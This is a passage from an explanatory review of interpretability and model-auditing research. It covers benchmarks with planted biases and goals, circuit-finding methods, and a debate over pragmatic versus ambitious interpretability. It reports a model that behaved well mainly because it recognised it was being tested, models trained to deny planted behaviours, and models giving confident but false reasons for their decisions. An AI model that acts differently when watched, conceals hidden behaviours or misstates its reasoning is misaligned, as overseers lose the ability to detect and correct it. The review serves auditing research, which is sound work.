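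The damage may also have affected the white-box tools. The logit lens improved most on models whose general knowledge and conversational ability improved most with retraining. In a separate collection of 19 small models with harmless quirks, the logit lens revealed more about models that had stayed closer to the original. Both findings are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them.

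To test a more realistic case, Wang and colleagues trained medical biases into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One version tended to choose lower doses for Asian patients. The team audited 163 variants and found no simple relation between realism and ease of detection. The Jacobian lens revealed more about models with the racial bias if they had kept more of the original model's medical knowledge, but less about models with a gender bias if they had kept more of the original's conversational ability.

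The study measures how close a model stays to its original, which isn't quite the same as how natural the planted behaviour is. A model that absorbed a racial bias from millions of medical texts might store it in a more scattered form than one that learned it from 2,000 constructed examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their own models have this problem, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a network. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training could be harder to find than any in these benchmarks.

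### Locating circuits and variables

Other benchmarks test whether a method finds the right place in a network, rather than whether it helps an auditor. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares methods on four tasks and five models. In one part, each method has to pick out the components and connections that matter most for a task, and its score depends on how well the resulting circuits, at various sizes, reproduce the model's behaviour. In the other, each method has to find where the model represents a particular variable, and interventions test its answer.

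The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect, often from gradients, or trained switches that turn components on and off. This agrees with Pando, where the useful tools also started from the output. Distributed alignment search was best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Alignment search had an advantage because, like a probe, it was trained on the variable it had to find.

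Researchers entered new methods in a competition later that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods improved the search for circuits and that non-linear maps substantially improved the search for variables. Sutter and colleagues' results make the gain from non-linear maps hard to interpret without each map's score on an untrained copy of the model.

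### Judging methods by their usefulness

Results like these have divided the field over its goals. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers fool themselves too easily without an objective test. It recommends choosing a task that stands in for a real safety problem, such as finding a planted goal. Researchers would then try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to more complicated ones only when those fail.

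The team attributes part of the change to its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction error without learning whether a lower error made them more useful. Testing them on practical tasks was more informative. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a dataset for it worked better.

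Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the new approach with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that tracked this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to understand the whole model to do this. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, likewise proposes judging research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

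Critics reply that such tests reward quick readouts. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a line of research can survive by beating a black-box baseline without producing any understanding. Pando partly supports this objection. RelP would rank the postcode first whether the lender ran the list program or the income program. That would be enough for a good score on the five existing districts, but the auditor still couldn't predict what would happen in a sixth.

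Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares black-box experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which reveals little with each experiment and can mislead, whereas a debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects understanding to carry over to future systems better than a fix that works for unknown reasons. Gao agrees that the field needs measurements, but wants them to test explanations directly, for instance by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from their descriptions. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he can think of.

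One reader answered that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a narrow question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Another proposal, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, would give much of the work to AI. It trains an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from the model's activations, but the information must pass through a short list of concepts that people can read. The assistant's predictions can be scored, though a person who reads the list may understand much less than the assistant does.

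The two sides agree more about testing than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind accepts that predicting the results of interventions is a good test, and Gao's sparse bracket circuit yielded a correct prediction of an error that nobody had yet seen. If Pando added new districts, or required auditors to predict the effect of a given change to the weights, it would give credit for explaining the procedure as well as for listing the important fields. The two sides still disagree about whether full explanations of large models will arrive soon enough, or at all, to justify the effort.

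### When to believe a model's own account

In Pando, asking for the model's reason raised accuracy by 8.8 points when the reason was true and lowered it by 1.9 points when the reason was false. The false reasons sounded as confident as the true ones and also included specific fields and thresholds, so an auditor could not have told them apart by their wording.

An auditor who can choose the cases can check a stated reason by changing the field it names. If the model writes that it said yes because oversight was low, the auditor can submit the same case with high oversight and see whether the answer changes. This would have quickly exposed Pando's false reasons, which named only fields that the tree never used. A reason that passes may still be incomplete, because other fields could matter in other cases. The more varied the changes whose effects it correctly predicts, the safer it is to use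 as a description of what the decisions depend on.

Such checks can't show whether a model's account describes the procedure it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it adds by carrying the 1, and that claim would pass any test on sums, but its attribution graph showed a different method.

Written reasoning is most informative when nobody has trained the model to give a particular account. Wang and colleagues trained their medical models only on answers, so the reasoning came from habits the models already had. The question-only auditor was more successful with models that mentioned the planted bias more often in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. After training against disclosure, as in AuditBench, a denial is very weak evidence. An admission isn't proof either, because honesty steering produced false ones, so the auditor has to look for the behaviour itself in both cases.

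That is hardest when the behaviour is rare or the model can recognise a test, because the auditor may never try a case that triggers the behaviour. Inside access can help the auditor choose which cases to try, as the features about AI governance did, and the auditor can then confirm the suspicion with ordinary questions.
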